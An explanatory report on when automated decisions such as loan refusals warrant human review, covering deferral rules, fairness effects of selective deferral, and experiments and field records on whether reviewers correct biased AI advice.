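Equally good review of both groups narrows the gap, because group A has more mistakes to correct. In the last row, review widens the gap even though it reduces the total, so a lender that looked only at the total would call it a success. This could happen without any hostility, for instance if the officers know what a local employer's payslip should look like but have rarely seen a foreign one.

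Officers can be much worse at catching group A's mistakes than group B's before the gap in points widens. If they catch 60% of group B's mistakes, the gap widens only when they catch less than about 22% of group A's. The ratio of the error rates can rise even when the gap narrows. At 25% detection in group A, the gap falls slightly, to 4.75 points, but group A's error rate rises from 2.7 to 3.2 times group B's.

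The cost test can widen the gap between the groups if a lender applies it to each one separately. With the detection rates in the last row, review gains €32 − €18.40 = €13.60 per file in group A and €36 − €19.40 = €16.60 in group B. At €15 a check, the lender would review only group B, which already has fewer errors, and the gap would rise to 5.83 points. Following the formula alone would leave group A to the software, when the sensible response is to find out why officers miss that group's mistakes.

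### Sending only the doubtful cases

If every file has the same chance of being wrong, the formula gives the same answer for every file, so the lender should check all of them or none. Factories have long used a similar rule. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a criterion for inspecting goods that calls for checking all of them or none. Papadakis applied it to several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that it matched practice. The criterion assumes that the factory monitors its process continuously and that no batch comes from a period when the process was out of control.

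If mistakes spread, the best policy can be to review some actions rather than all or none. Darapaneni and colleagues model a software agent whose unreviewed actions build on one another, so that harm per action rises with the unchecked share. In one version of their model, it is best to review about a fifth of the actions even when the initial harm per action is only a third of the cost of a check. They present the model as conceptual, without measured parameters, and the exact share depends on how fast errors spread.

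A more common reason to review only part of the output is that some files are more doubtful than others. *Selective deferral* means sending only some outputs to a person, usually those the system rates as least certain. Suppose the software marks 200 of 1,000 loan files as doubtful, and it gets 17% of those wrong and 2% of the other 800. It then makes 34 + 16 = 50 mistakes, the same 5% error rate as before.

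Officers who review the 200 doubtful files correct 13.6 mistakes and introduce 1.7. This saves the lender about €23,900, before subtracting €3,000 for staff time. If they also review the other 800 files, they correct another 6.4 mistakes but introduce 7.8 more, and the extra staff time costs €12,000. Compared with no review, the lender is almost €21,000 better off if officers review only the doubtful files and €6,000 better off if they review all of them.

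The theory of when a decision warrants review began with pattern-recognition machines. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a machine that can refuse to classify an item, an ability known as the *reject option*. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs some smaller amount, the machine should reject an item whenever the chance of error exceeds the cost of rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which a rejection costs 0.2. The machine decides "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, decides "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise rejects the item. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that a rejection must cost less than 0.5, since a random guess between two classes is wrong only half the time.

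Chow's rule puts a fixed price on a rejection, whatever happens to the item afterwards. For a lender whose officers make mistakes, rearranging the formula above gives a more useful threshold. A file should go to an officer when its chance of being wrong exceeds

(c/H + w) / (d + w)

For the loans, the threshold is (0.0075 + 0.01) / (0.40 + 0.01), or about 4.3%. If the officers were perfect, it would be only €15/€2,000, or 0.75%. A lender that assumed its officers were perfect would therefore send them all 1,000 files, including the 800 where their review does more harm than good. For a mortgage with €8,000 at stake and the same check, the threshold is 2.9%. For a credit-card limit with €40 at stake, it is 94%, so in practice no request would qualify for review.

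Officers are also better at some files than others. Learning to defer, which *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced as a generalisation of the reject option, trains software to take this into account. In one of the paper's examples, a model is bad at recognising unpigmented melanoma. The reject option would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide, however uncertain its prediction. Under the exact rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the model defers when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. The paper also allows for a penalty each time the model consults the expert, in which case the expert must be more likely to be right by enough to offset the penalty.

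The same logic can serve fairness. Madras and colleagues propose that a model defer less often to a reviewer on cases from a group the reviewer is biased against. They tested the idea on records of American defendants and on health insurance data, using computer models with deliberately added errors as the reviewers. In one test, the reviewer had information the model lacked but was less accurate overall and decided erratically about one subgroup. The system learned to send it fewer of that subgroup's cases, and the two together outperformed either alone. To learn where its own loan officers are weak, a lender would need many of their past decisions with known right answers, but it rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

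### How deferral by confidence affects groups

All these rules depend on a reliable estimate of the chance that an output is wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not the best rule when the model's probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. If the probabilities are less reliable for one group of people, using the same threshold for everyone can disadvantage that group.

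Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured this on five image and text datasets. They let each model abstain on the cases where it was least confident and tracked each group's accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On one language task, when the model answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On a set of celebrity photographs, the worst-off group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

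The cause is confident mistakes. One of the models was used to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead and then miss the fluid in patients who don't have a tube yet. Its confidence on those images may be high, in which case they aren't passed to a person. In these experiments, a group meant a combination of the right answer and some other feature, such as fluid without a tube, and was not always demographic.

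Jones and colleagues measured accuracy only on the cases the models kept. The gap between groups can also widen once people have reviewed the rest. Suppose software makes 10 mistakes per 100 applicants in one group and 20 in another. It marks the files containing 8 of the first group's mistakes as doubtful, but only 6 of the second group's, because it misreads foreign credit histories with high confidence. If officers review the doubtful files, correct half of the mistakes in them and introduce none, 6 mistakes remain in the first group and 17 in the second. The gap grows from 10 points to 11, even though the officers were equally good with both groups.

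Models trained to be about equally accurate across groups before any abstention largely avoided the problem in these experiments. That training requires data on each person's group, which an organisation may not have. More recent work has not made fairness a standard part of deferral. The method in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) has no explicit fairness constraint, and the paper warns that the pattern of deferred loan applications could reveal demographic information. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that existing fairness benchmarks for medical imaging leave out deferral.

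The opposite problem arises when the model's predictions are too often uncertain for one group. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examine a lender that withholds the model's prediction whenever its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so that a loan officer decides alone. Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with sparse or incomplete credit records. Members of these groups would wait longer than equally creditworthy applicants from other groups, and their outcomes would depend more on which officer they got. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this could be indirect discrimination under British law.

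Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer the uncertain prediction with a yellow warning flag. This keeps everyone in the same process and retains the information in the model's prediction. They argue for this on legal grounds and say it is uncertain whether the flag improves decisions. An officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse, which would hurt the applicants the lender meant to protect.

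Deferral also changes how well people review. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays where only about 3% of the training images showed the condition of interest. When the methods passed 10% of all images to a person, they passed on 38% to 48% of those showing the condition. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the set, but only 62% when they made up nine-tenths.

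Accuracy fell on the common type of item, whereas the usual finding is that inspectors miss rare ones. The researchers suspect that people expect a mixture and start to doubt a long run of identical answers, though they describe the evidence as exploratory. A loan officer reviewing refusals that are almost all mistaken might likewise confirm some of them because so many reversals in a row feel wrong. The officer would then detect a smaller share of errors than the lender measured on a balanced sample of files.

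### What the calculation leaves out

Some harms, such as being refused without a hearing or because of one's ethnicity, have no obvious price. The lender could add a sum to H for them, but the result would then depend on a made-up number. It is more honest to leave the sum out and decide separately whether people are owed a hearing.

American constitutional law has a test that resembles the formula but uses no numbers. In the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a man whose disability benefits had stopped argued that he should have had a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors that correspond roughly to the formula's variables: his interest in the payments (H), the risk of error together with the probable value of extra safeguards (e and d), and the burden on the government (c).

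The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him, reasoning that such decisions usually depend on routine medical reports, that the benefits weren't based on financial need, and that anyone who won a later appeal would receive back pay, though that could take more than a year. It distinguished an earlier case about welfare payments, where a mistake could leave someone with nothing to live on while they waited. But the Court was weighing only what had to happen *before* the payments stopped. It started from the principle that a person must get some form of hearing before losing such an interest for good, and it didn't make that principle depend on cost.

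Rights against discrimination can work in the same way. As Sargeant and colleagues explain, a British organisation can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and a cost calculation might help show this. With narrow exceptions, it can't use that defence for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. A lender that refuses people because of their race therefore can't defend itself by saying that checking each refusal would have cost €15.

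The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose half of the lender's 50 mistakes per 1,000 files are scattered typing errors, of which officers catch 80%. The other half come from a fault at the credit bureau that looks convincing in every file, so officers catch none. Overall, they catch 40%. If the bureau fault triples the next month, there are 100 mistakes and officers still catch only 20. Detection is then half what the lender expects, in a month when mistakes have doubled. Correlated mistakes can also make a single discovery worth far more than the €2,000 the formula assigns to one correction. If an officer works out that the bureau attaches debts to addresses instead of people, the lender can correct every affected file.

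Finally, the average harm per case is a poor measure of a harm that millions of people share. Suppose the music service makes 50 million recommendations a day. If 5% are errors and each error does 5 cents of harm, the total is €125,000 a day. Checking every song would cost more than €4 million, so reviewing single songs is still a waste, but one analyst who reduced the error rate by a tenth would prevent €12,500 of harm a day. Total harm can also rise while the error rate falls, if volume grows fast enough. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, and ends up with 50% more harmful approvals.

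The 5 cents may also be the wrong harm to count. If the software recommends women's songs slightly less often than equally popular songs by men, each listener loses almost nothing, and no one reviewing a single recommendation would object. But the women's income depends on the total number of recommendations, so they could lose a good part of it.

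## Controlled experiments on whether reviewers correct unfair outputs

A lender rarely learns which of its refusals were mistakes, so it can only guess how often its officers catch the software's errors. In an experiment, researchers choose the software's outputs and know which ones are wrong or biased. They also randomly assign reviewers to different versions of the software. If one group of reviewers then treats women worse than another group does, the software is the likely cause. The drawback is that no real jobs or loans are at stake.

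Early experiments gave reason to doubt that reviewers would correct a system's unfairness. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to assess criminal defendants with an algorithm's help, and varied the defendants' race. According to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants agreed with the algorithm more when it confirmed their prejudices by rating a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) describes a different problem, in which professional recruiters with a better AI made less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

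### Professionals with a fair or a biased AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested whether professionals stop an AI from discriminating. To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany in February 2023. The participants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for work. To represent creditworthiness, they also received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and chose how much of it to return. On average, people got 61 sums right and returned 108 units.

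The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Accuracy was about 91% for the generic models and 85% for the fair ones, although the researchers had no separate test data and warn that these figures may be too high.

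In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals from the two countries chose among these applicants. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with no AI (460 people), the fair AI (474) or the generic AI (477). Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. HR professionals earned 4 units (about 17 cents) for each sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, and bankers received the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

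Before they started, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those with an AI then saw its preferences in the same format, so users of the generic AI could see that it favoured men. The researchers also told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. For each pair, the screen showed a grade for every characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant.

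The professionals followed the advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. They earned no more with an AI than without one, and were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

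The AI advice still affected who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The generic AI also pushed their choices towards Germans, while the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own stated preferences had about the same influence in all three groups, which removes the worry that an unbiased score might help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely.

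Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight didn't prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), adds that oversight may perpetuate it. Both conclusions depend on the comparison used. Professionals who had the generic AI treated women worse than those who chose alone did. But if the generic AI had decided alone, it would have picked the higher-graded applicant every time, and it would probably have favoured men much more than the professionals did, since they ignored most of its advice. The experiment had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show how much of the bias the reviewers removed. They ignored the fair AI just as often, so any bias they removed came from ignoring advice in general.

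### Equally qualified candidates and a racially biased AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, examined racial bias in choosing whom to interview. Its data cover 528 people in the United States who completed 1,526 screenings online. In each, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any screening where a participant chose him.

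All the candidates were men. Their names and affiliations, such as a role in a Black student union, indicated their race. To make the résumés equally good, the researchers had 40 other people rate work histories without names, then used the four with the most similar ratings for each job. The 16 jobs were split evenly between well-paid ones, such as nurse practitioner, and badly paid ones, such as housekeeper.

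Participants did one round without AI and three with it. A neutral AI recommended one qualified candidate from each racial group. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI favoured one group some of the time. The researchers based its preference for White candidates on how three real language models ranked résumés, and also tested the reverse preference.

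Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to take two from one racial group and one from the other. The table shows how often White candidates were the majority among those the AI favoured and among those people chose.

| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
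| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People followed the AI up to 90% of the time, but that figure comes from severe bias in high-status jobs. The results for moderate bias are more worrying in practice, because that level is closer to what real models produce, and people's choices matched the AI's bias almost exactly. They resisted a little only when the bias was severe.

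The selection-rate ratio has to be calculated from these percentages. If White candidates are the majority of those selected 90% of the time, each White candidate has a 95% chance of selection and each non-White candidate a 55% chance, which gives a ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias in high-status jobs, the chances are 87.5% and 62.5%, and the ratio is 0.71. The ratio couldn't fall below 0.5 in this format, because even someone who accepted both recommendations had to add a candidate from the other group.

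Because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI did not make participants' choices less accurate. Participants were in much the same position as the officers who confirmed the refusals of southern loan applicants, where each decision was defensible and the decisions were unfair only when taken together. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that biased advice can decide close cases, but it doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate on an AI's advice.

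Participants all did the round without AI first, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the difference between that round and the others. Neither can explain why people chose White candidates after one kind of advice and non-White candidates after the opposite kind.

Participants also took an implicit association test, which many employers use in bias training. It measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into combined categories such as "White" and "high status". Half the versions of the experiment put the test before the screening and half put it after. Among people who took the test first, the preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs was 13 percentage points higher, and the preference for Hispanic candidates was 12.7 points higher. In the Asian version, the difference was in low-status jobs, where the preference for Asian candidates was 12.6 points lower.

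The effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the separate comparisons was significant. Test scores didn't predict people's choices either. These results don't give employers good reason to rely on a five-minute test to offset a biased AI.

### When the algorithm doesn't know the group but the reviewer does

The JRC's fair AI ignored gender and nationality, but the professionals could see both. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) use a mathematical model to show how hiding group membership from the algorithm but not from the human decision-maker can make the final decisions less equal.

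Suppose a loan officer believes that southern applicants default 10 percentage points more often than similar northern ones, when the real difference is 2 points. The lender's software shows him the average default rate for people with a given income and credit history. If the average combines north and south, he may learn that defaults are rarer than he thought, but he then lowers his estimate for both groups equally and still believes in a 10-point gap. If the software shows a separate average for each group, he can learn that the gap is smaller than he believed. If he gives the software's figures three-quarters of the weight and his own beliefs one quarter, his estimate of the gap falls to 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 points.

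Without the officer, the combined average would leave no gap between the groups, and the separate averages would leave a gap of 2 points. With the officer, the separate averages treat the groups more equally, leaving a gap of 4 points instead of 10. They also make his predictions more accurate, so in this case the lender doesn't have to choose between accuracy and equal treatment.

The argument applies only if the officer's bias is a mistaken belief that evidence can correct, not if he simply dislikes southerners. It also requires sound data, because he would learn the wrong lesson from records of past discrimination. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that there may be legal and ethical reasons to keep protected characteristics out of an algorithm anyway.

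In one experiment, 1,241 people made 14,248 guesses about how others had scored on a maths test, and earned more for accurate guesses. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and an average score from earlier test-takers. For some participants this average combined men and women, and for others it covered only people of the test-taker's gender. Women had scored higher on average.

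Participants guessed that men had done better when given the combined average, but the difference between their guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero when they were given the separate averages. The model predicts this result, but it holds only when the sample reflects the real mix of test-takers, among whom fewer women had a four-year degree. Among men and women with similar ages and education, participants with the combined average rated the sexes about equally. The separate averages led participants to rate women higher, which brought their guesses closer to the truth but widened the gap between the sexes.

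Participants apparently misunderstood how education relates to maths scores for men and women. They didn't rate women below men with similar profiles. The paper calls these results preliminary. They support the modest conclusion that a lender can't infer how fair its officers' decisions will be from the fairness of the software's predictions.

### Higher acceptance, lower accuracy

Reviewers may fail to improve decisions even when no group is at a disadvantage. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average, and selected estimates that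 differed by at most 2 percentile points.

Participants who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged preferred the model 66% of the time. Letting others adjust the estimate raised this rate by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but it also slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 percentile points without adjustments to 18.0 with them.

These reviewers changed 63% of the estimates, but they adjusted the least accurate ones slightly less often than the rest, and by smaller amounts. They adjusted 60% of the estimates in the least accurate quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of the others. Their adjustments averaged 9.6 points for the least accurate quarter and 11.3 points for the others.

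This probably happened because the participants couldn't tell good estimates from bad ones. They had the same nine facts as the model and never learned whether a prediction was right. The experiment is therefore evidence against asking people to second-guess a prediction using only the data the model had. It has little bearing on review that adds facts, such as the woman's letter about the previous tenant.

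### Deciding before seeing the advice

Psychologists use the term *cognitive forcing function* for a design that makes people stop and think before accepting advice. In the simplest version, reviewers record their own decision first. Green, in the review discussed earlier, counted this among the more promising designs. Agudo and colleagues tested how long the benefit lasts.

In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases after reading witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI also gave an assessment, which contradicted the witnesses in the last case. Half the participants saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half gave their judgement first.

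In the case with the wrong assessment, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's assessment. The first group then saw the wrong assessment too and could confirm or change their answers. After that, 43.2% of them were right, which wasn't significantly better than the 34.2% in the other group at the same step.

Only 25 of the 150 people ended up agreeing with the AI's incorrect assessment. Many others chose a "medium" probability of guilt, halfway between the witnesses' accounts and the AI's assessment, which was also wrong. Counting only the people who agreed with the AI would have missed most of the wrong answers.

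A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave a similar result. The researchers had removed all ambiguous statements, and the AI was wrong in three cases. People who judged the cases before seeing the AI's assessment were closer to the evidence. When the witness statements pointed to innocence, this group put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, against 28 for people who had already seen the wrong assessment. But once both groups had seen the AI's advice, only 31.3% and 29.5% correctly judged all three cases where the AI was wrong.

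For the lender, this suggests that an officer's first judgement is worth recording, but that the same officer shouldn't have to reconcile it with the score. Agudo and colleagues propose that an auditor or committee examine disagreements between the person and the AI. This preserves the independent judgement but takes up a second person's time for each dispute.

Other forcing functions have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the designs that best reduced overreliance to be frustrating or cumbersome. Staff who dislike a step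 may find ways around it, for instance by entering an arbitrary initial answer to see the score.

### Explaining the advice

Green found that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. They can also help, but in five studies with 731 people, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, they reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it.

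The lender can therefore test an explanation by whether it gives an officer something specific to check. If the explanation is "Refused because of an unpaid debt registered at this address in 2021", the officer can compare the date with the woman's tenancy agreement in a minute. But to check whether "Payment history contributed 40% of the risk score" was reasonable, the officer would have to assess the application from scratch.

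*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI suggestions to tutors and ordinary online participants, who judged material from tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who worked without it, whether the suggestion came as a label alone, with written reasons or with highlighted passages.

### Showing reviewers how biased the AI is

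*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments to test whether explaining an AI's bias to people makes their own decisions fairer. Most explanations concern a single prediction, but participants in this experiment saw a chart of how biased the AI was overall, which ethnic group it was biased against, and which features contributed to the bias.

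The 48 participants were non-experts from the United States, split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They decided whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from COMPAS data, the records behind the risk score in the *Loomis* case. The researchers used each criminal history in profiles of Black and White men and women, so that neither race nor sex was related to reoffending.

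Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a fairness chart, in varying order. The recommendations were designed to be right exactly half the time and the charts were randomly generated, so neither could help participants predict who would reoffend.

The researchers measured the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates, then averaged these differences. The average fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts. The gap between male and female candidates fell from 24.5 to 17.2 to 11.0. Several other measures of unfairness also fell significantly between the first condition and the last.

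But the number of decisions doubled at each step, which makes the gaps hard to compare. Someone who judges four Black and four White candidates without bias can easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates in each group, chance tends to produce a smaller gap. The last row of the table gives the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' actual accuracy.

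| Average gap in accuracy (percentage points) | No AI, 8 decisions | AI advice, 16 decisions | AI advice and chart, 32 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and White candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected from chance alone | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |

Chance alone would therefore produce a fall of about the same size. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions, but that result is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The charts may still have helped, but the researchers would need to give every condition the same number of decisions to find out.

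The other results are mixed. Among the people participants denied parole, the share who went on to reoffend rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the charts. But that figure is unstable when a participant makes only eight decisions, and overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the charts and 56.6% with them, so automation bias didn't fall significantly. The charts also lowered the system's usability score from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100.

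### Why the results differ

The JRC's professionals largely ignored their AI's recommendations, while the American participants copied theirs, probably largely because the tasks differed. The JRC's applicants varied in age, income, education and interview score, and the professionals had just written down what they were looking for, so they had their own reasons to choose. The American participants had four equally good candidates, four minutes and no obvious way to decide except to follow the AI. Loan officers are likely to follow an AI in the same way when an applicant is near the cut-off and they could justify either decision.

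Differences in pay seem less important. The JRC paid people for good choices, as did Sele and Chugunova, but in both experiments people would have done better to leave the AI's advice alone. The American participants received a flat $8.65. None of these people risked a reprimand for approving a bad loan, but that risk wouldn't necessarily make reviewers fairer. In follow-up interviews, the JRC's professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

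Expertise seems to help somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors who saw only the AI's label were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 75.5% for the online participants. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, to identify military targets, then gave them advice and let them reconsider. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think training may be the reason but can't prove it, since people who choose a military academy may differ in other ways.

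Neither study measured whether experts correct unfairness between groups. The JRC's professionals didn't reliably correct it, but Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters on the job in Denmark chose a more gender-balanced set of candidates than their software recommended. Experience may also teach people little if they never learn which of their decisions were wrong. An employer can partly provide that feedback by planting test errors.

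Reviewers also need to notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues separately analysed participants who said the AI's recommendations hadn't been important to them. When a severely biased AI followed the usual stereotype, favouring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones, these participants' choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average. When the AI reversed the stereotype, their choices moved by 49 points. They may have recognised and discounted the familiar prejudice but missed the bias they weren't expecting. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reviewers will be worst at catching unfairness they haven't been warned about.

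Warning reviewers isn't enough either. The JRC told its professionals that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how many plus signs an applicant received for being a man. They could have discounted those plus signs, but they still favoured men. They also had a reason not to discount them, because the researchers paid them for picking strong performers and the biased model predicted performance better.

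## Records of deployed systems with human reviewers

Records from working systems show what staff do when somebody's job, child or freedom depends on the result. But researchers seldom control who sees the software's output and rarely know which outputs were wrong.

To test whether review makes an automated system fairer, researchers need to compare the reviewed decisions with what the software would have decided alone. A comparison with the decisions people made before they had the software shows what the software contributes, not what the reviewers do. Organisations rarely let such software decide alone, so researchers usually have to work out what it would have decided.

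### Recruiters at Jobindex

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has given them a list of 100 candidates whenever they open a job. They can go through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search by hand. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters checked the list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for the other 21,695.

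The table shows the selection-rate ratio (women's rate divided by men's) at each stage. A recruiter "views" a candidate by seeing a short summary and "clicks" to read more. The figure for AI alone is what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the candidates at the top of the list for each job, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted.

| | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
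|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all jobs | – | – | 0.699 |
| List skipped, manual search only | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| List checked, all candidates | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| List checked, candidates from the list | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
| List checked, candidates from later searches | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

The most reliable comparison uses only the jobs where recruiters checked the AI's list. For those jobs, the top of the list had a ratio of 0.710, and the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. Both figures cover the same jobs, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap. The recruiters chose a more balanced group than the software would have, even when they picked from its list.

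Kaya and Bogers also conclude that the list and manual search together produce fairer results than manual search alone. That claim is weaker because recruiters chose which jobs to use the list for, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. The AI's ratio was 0.710 for the jobs where they used the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The AI's ratio therefore favoured men by about 0.03 more in the jobs where recruiters skipped the list, before they had done anything. Using the list is associated with an advantage of only 0.04 (0.854 against 0.813), so most of it could come from the choice of jobs.

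It isn't clear how the recruiters improved the balance, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender from them. Kaya and Bogers, who had to infer many candidates' gender from first names, suggest that recruiters may have wanted more diverse shortlists, consciously or not, but that is hard to do without knowing who is a woman. Perhaps the software undervalued some women's CVs and careful readers noticed that those candidates suited the job. The software may have picked up an older bias from the period when recruiters still saw names and photos. The result may not carry over to reviewers who can see which group an applicant belongs to, as they could in the Joint Research Centre and Washington experiments.

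The ratios in the table don't adjust for qualifications either. Kaya and Bogers use a conditional measure, but they calculated these figures over all CVs online in a given month, so a large number of electrician vacancies could lower the ratio on its own. A separate analysis compares candidates within each of 87 job categories, and recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 74 of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most CVs are from women, but 1.39 for executives and board members.

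Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired, so the study couldn't measure whether the recruiters chose better candidates. The company knows only how candidates respond. About 15% of those contacted responded positively, 14% negatively, and the rest not at all. Jobs with a more balanced group of candidates had a very slightly higher rate of positive responses, so balance didn't seem to reduce candidates' interest. The study therefore shows that review changed the totals, but not that it corrected mistakes. Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data.

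### Two comparisons in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports about children the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which rates the risk to each child from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records about the family, such as earlier reports and time in jail, to estimate the chance that a court will remove the child from home within two years. The first version also predicted whether somebody would report the child again, and showed staff the higher of the two scores.

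State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse, so the tool affects only the other reports, which mostly concern neglect. The default for the highest scores is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report. Staff can freely depart from lower scores.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They originally found that workers had cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then sent them a new dataset with more reliable identity numbers for the children and advised them to exclude different cases. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*,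 repeated the calculations, with these results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

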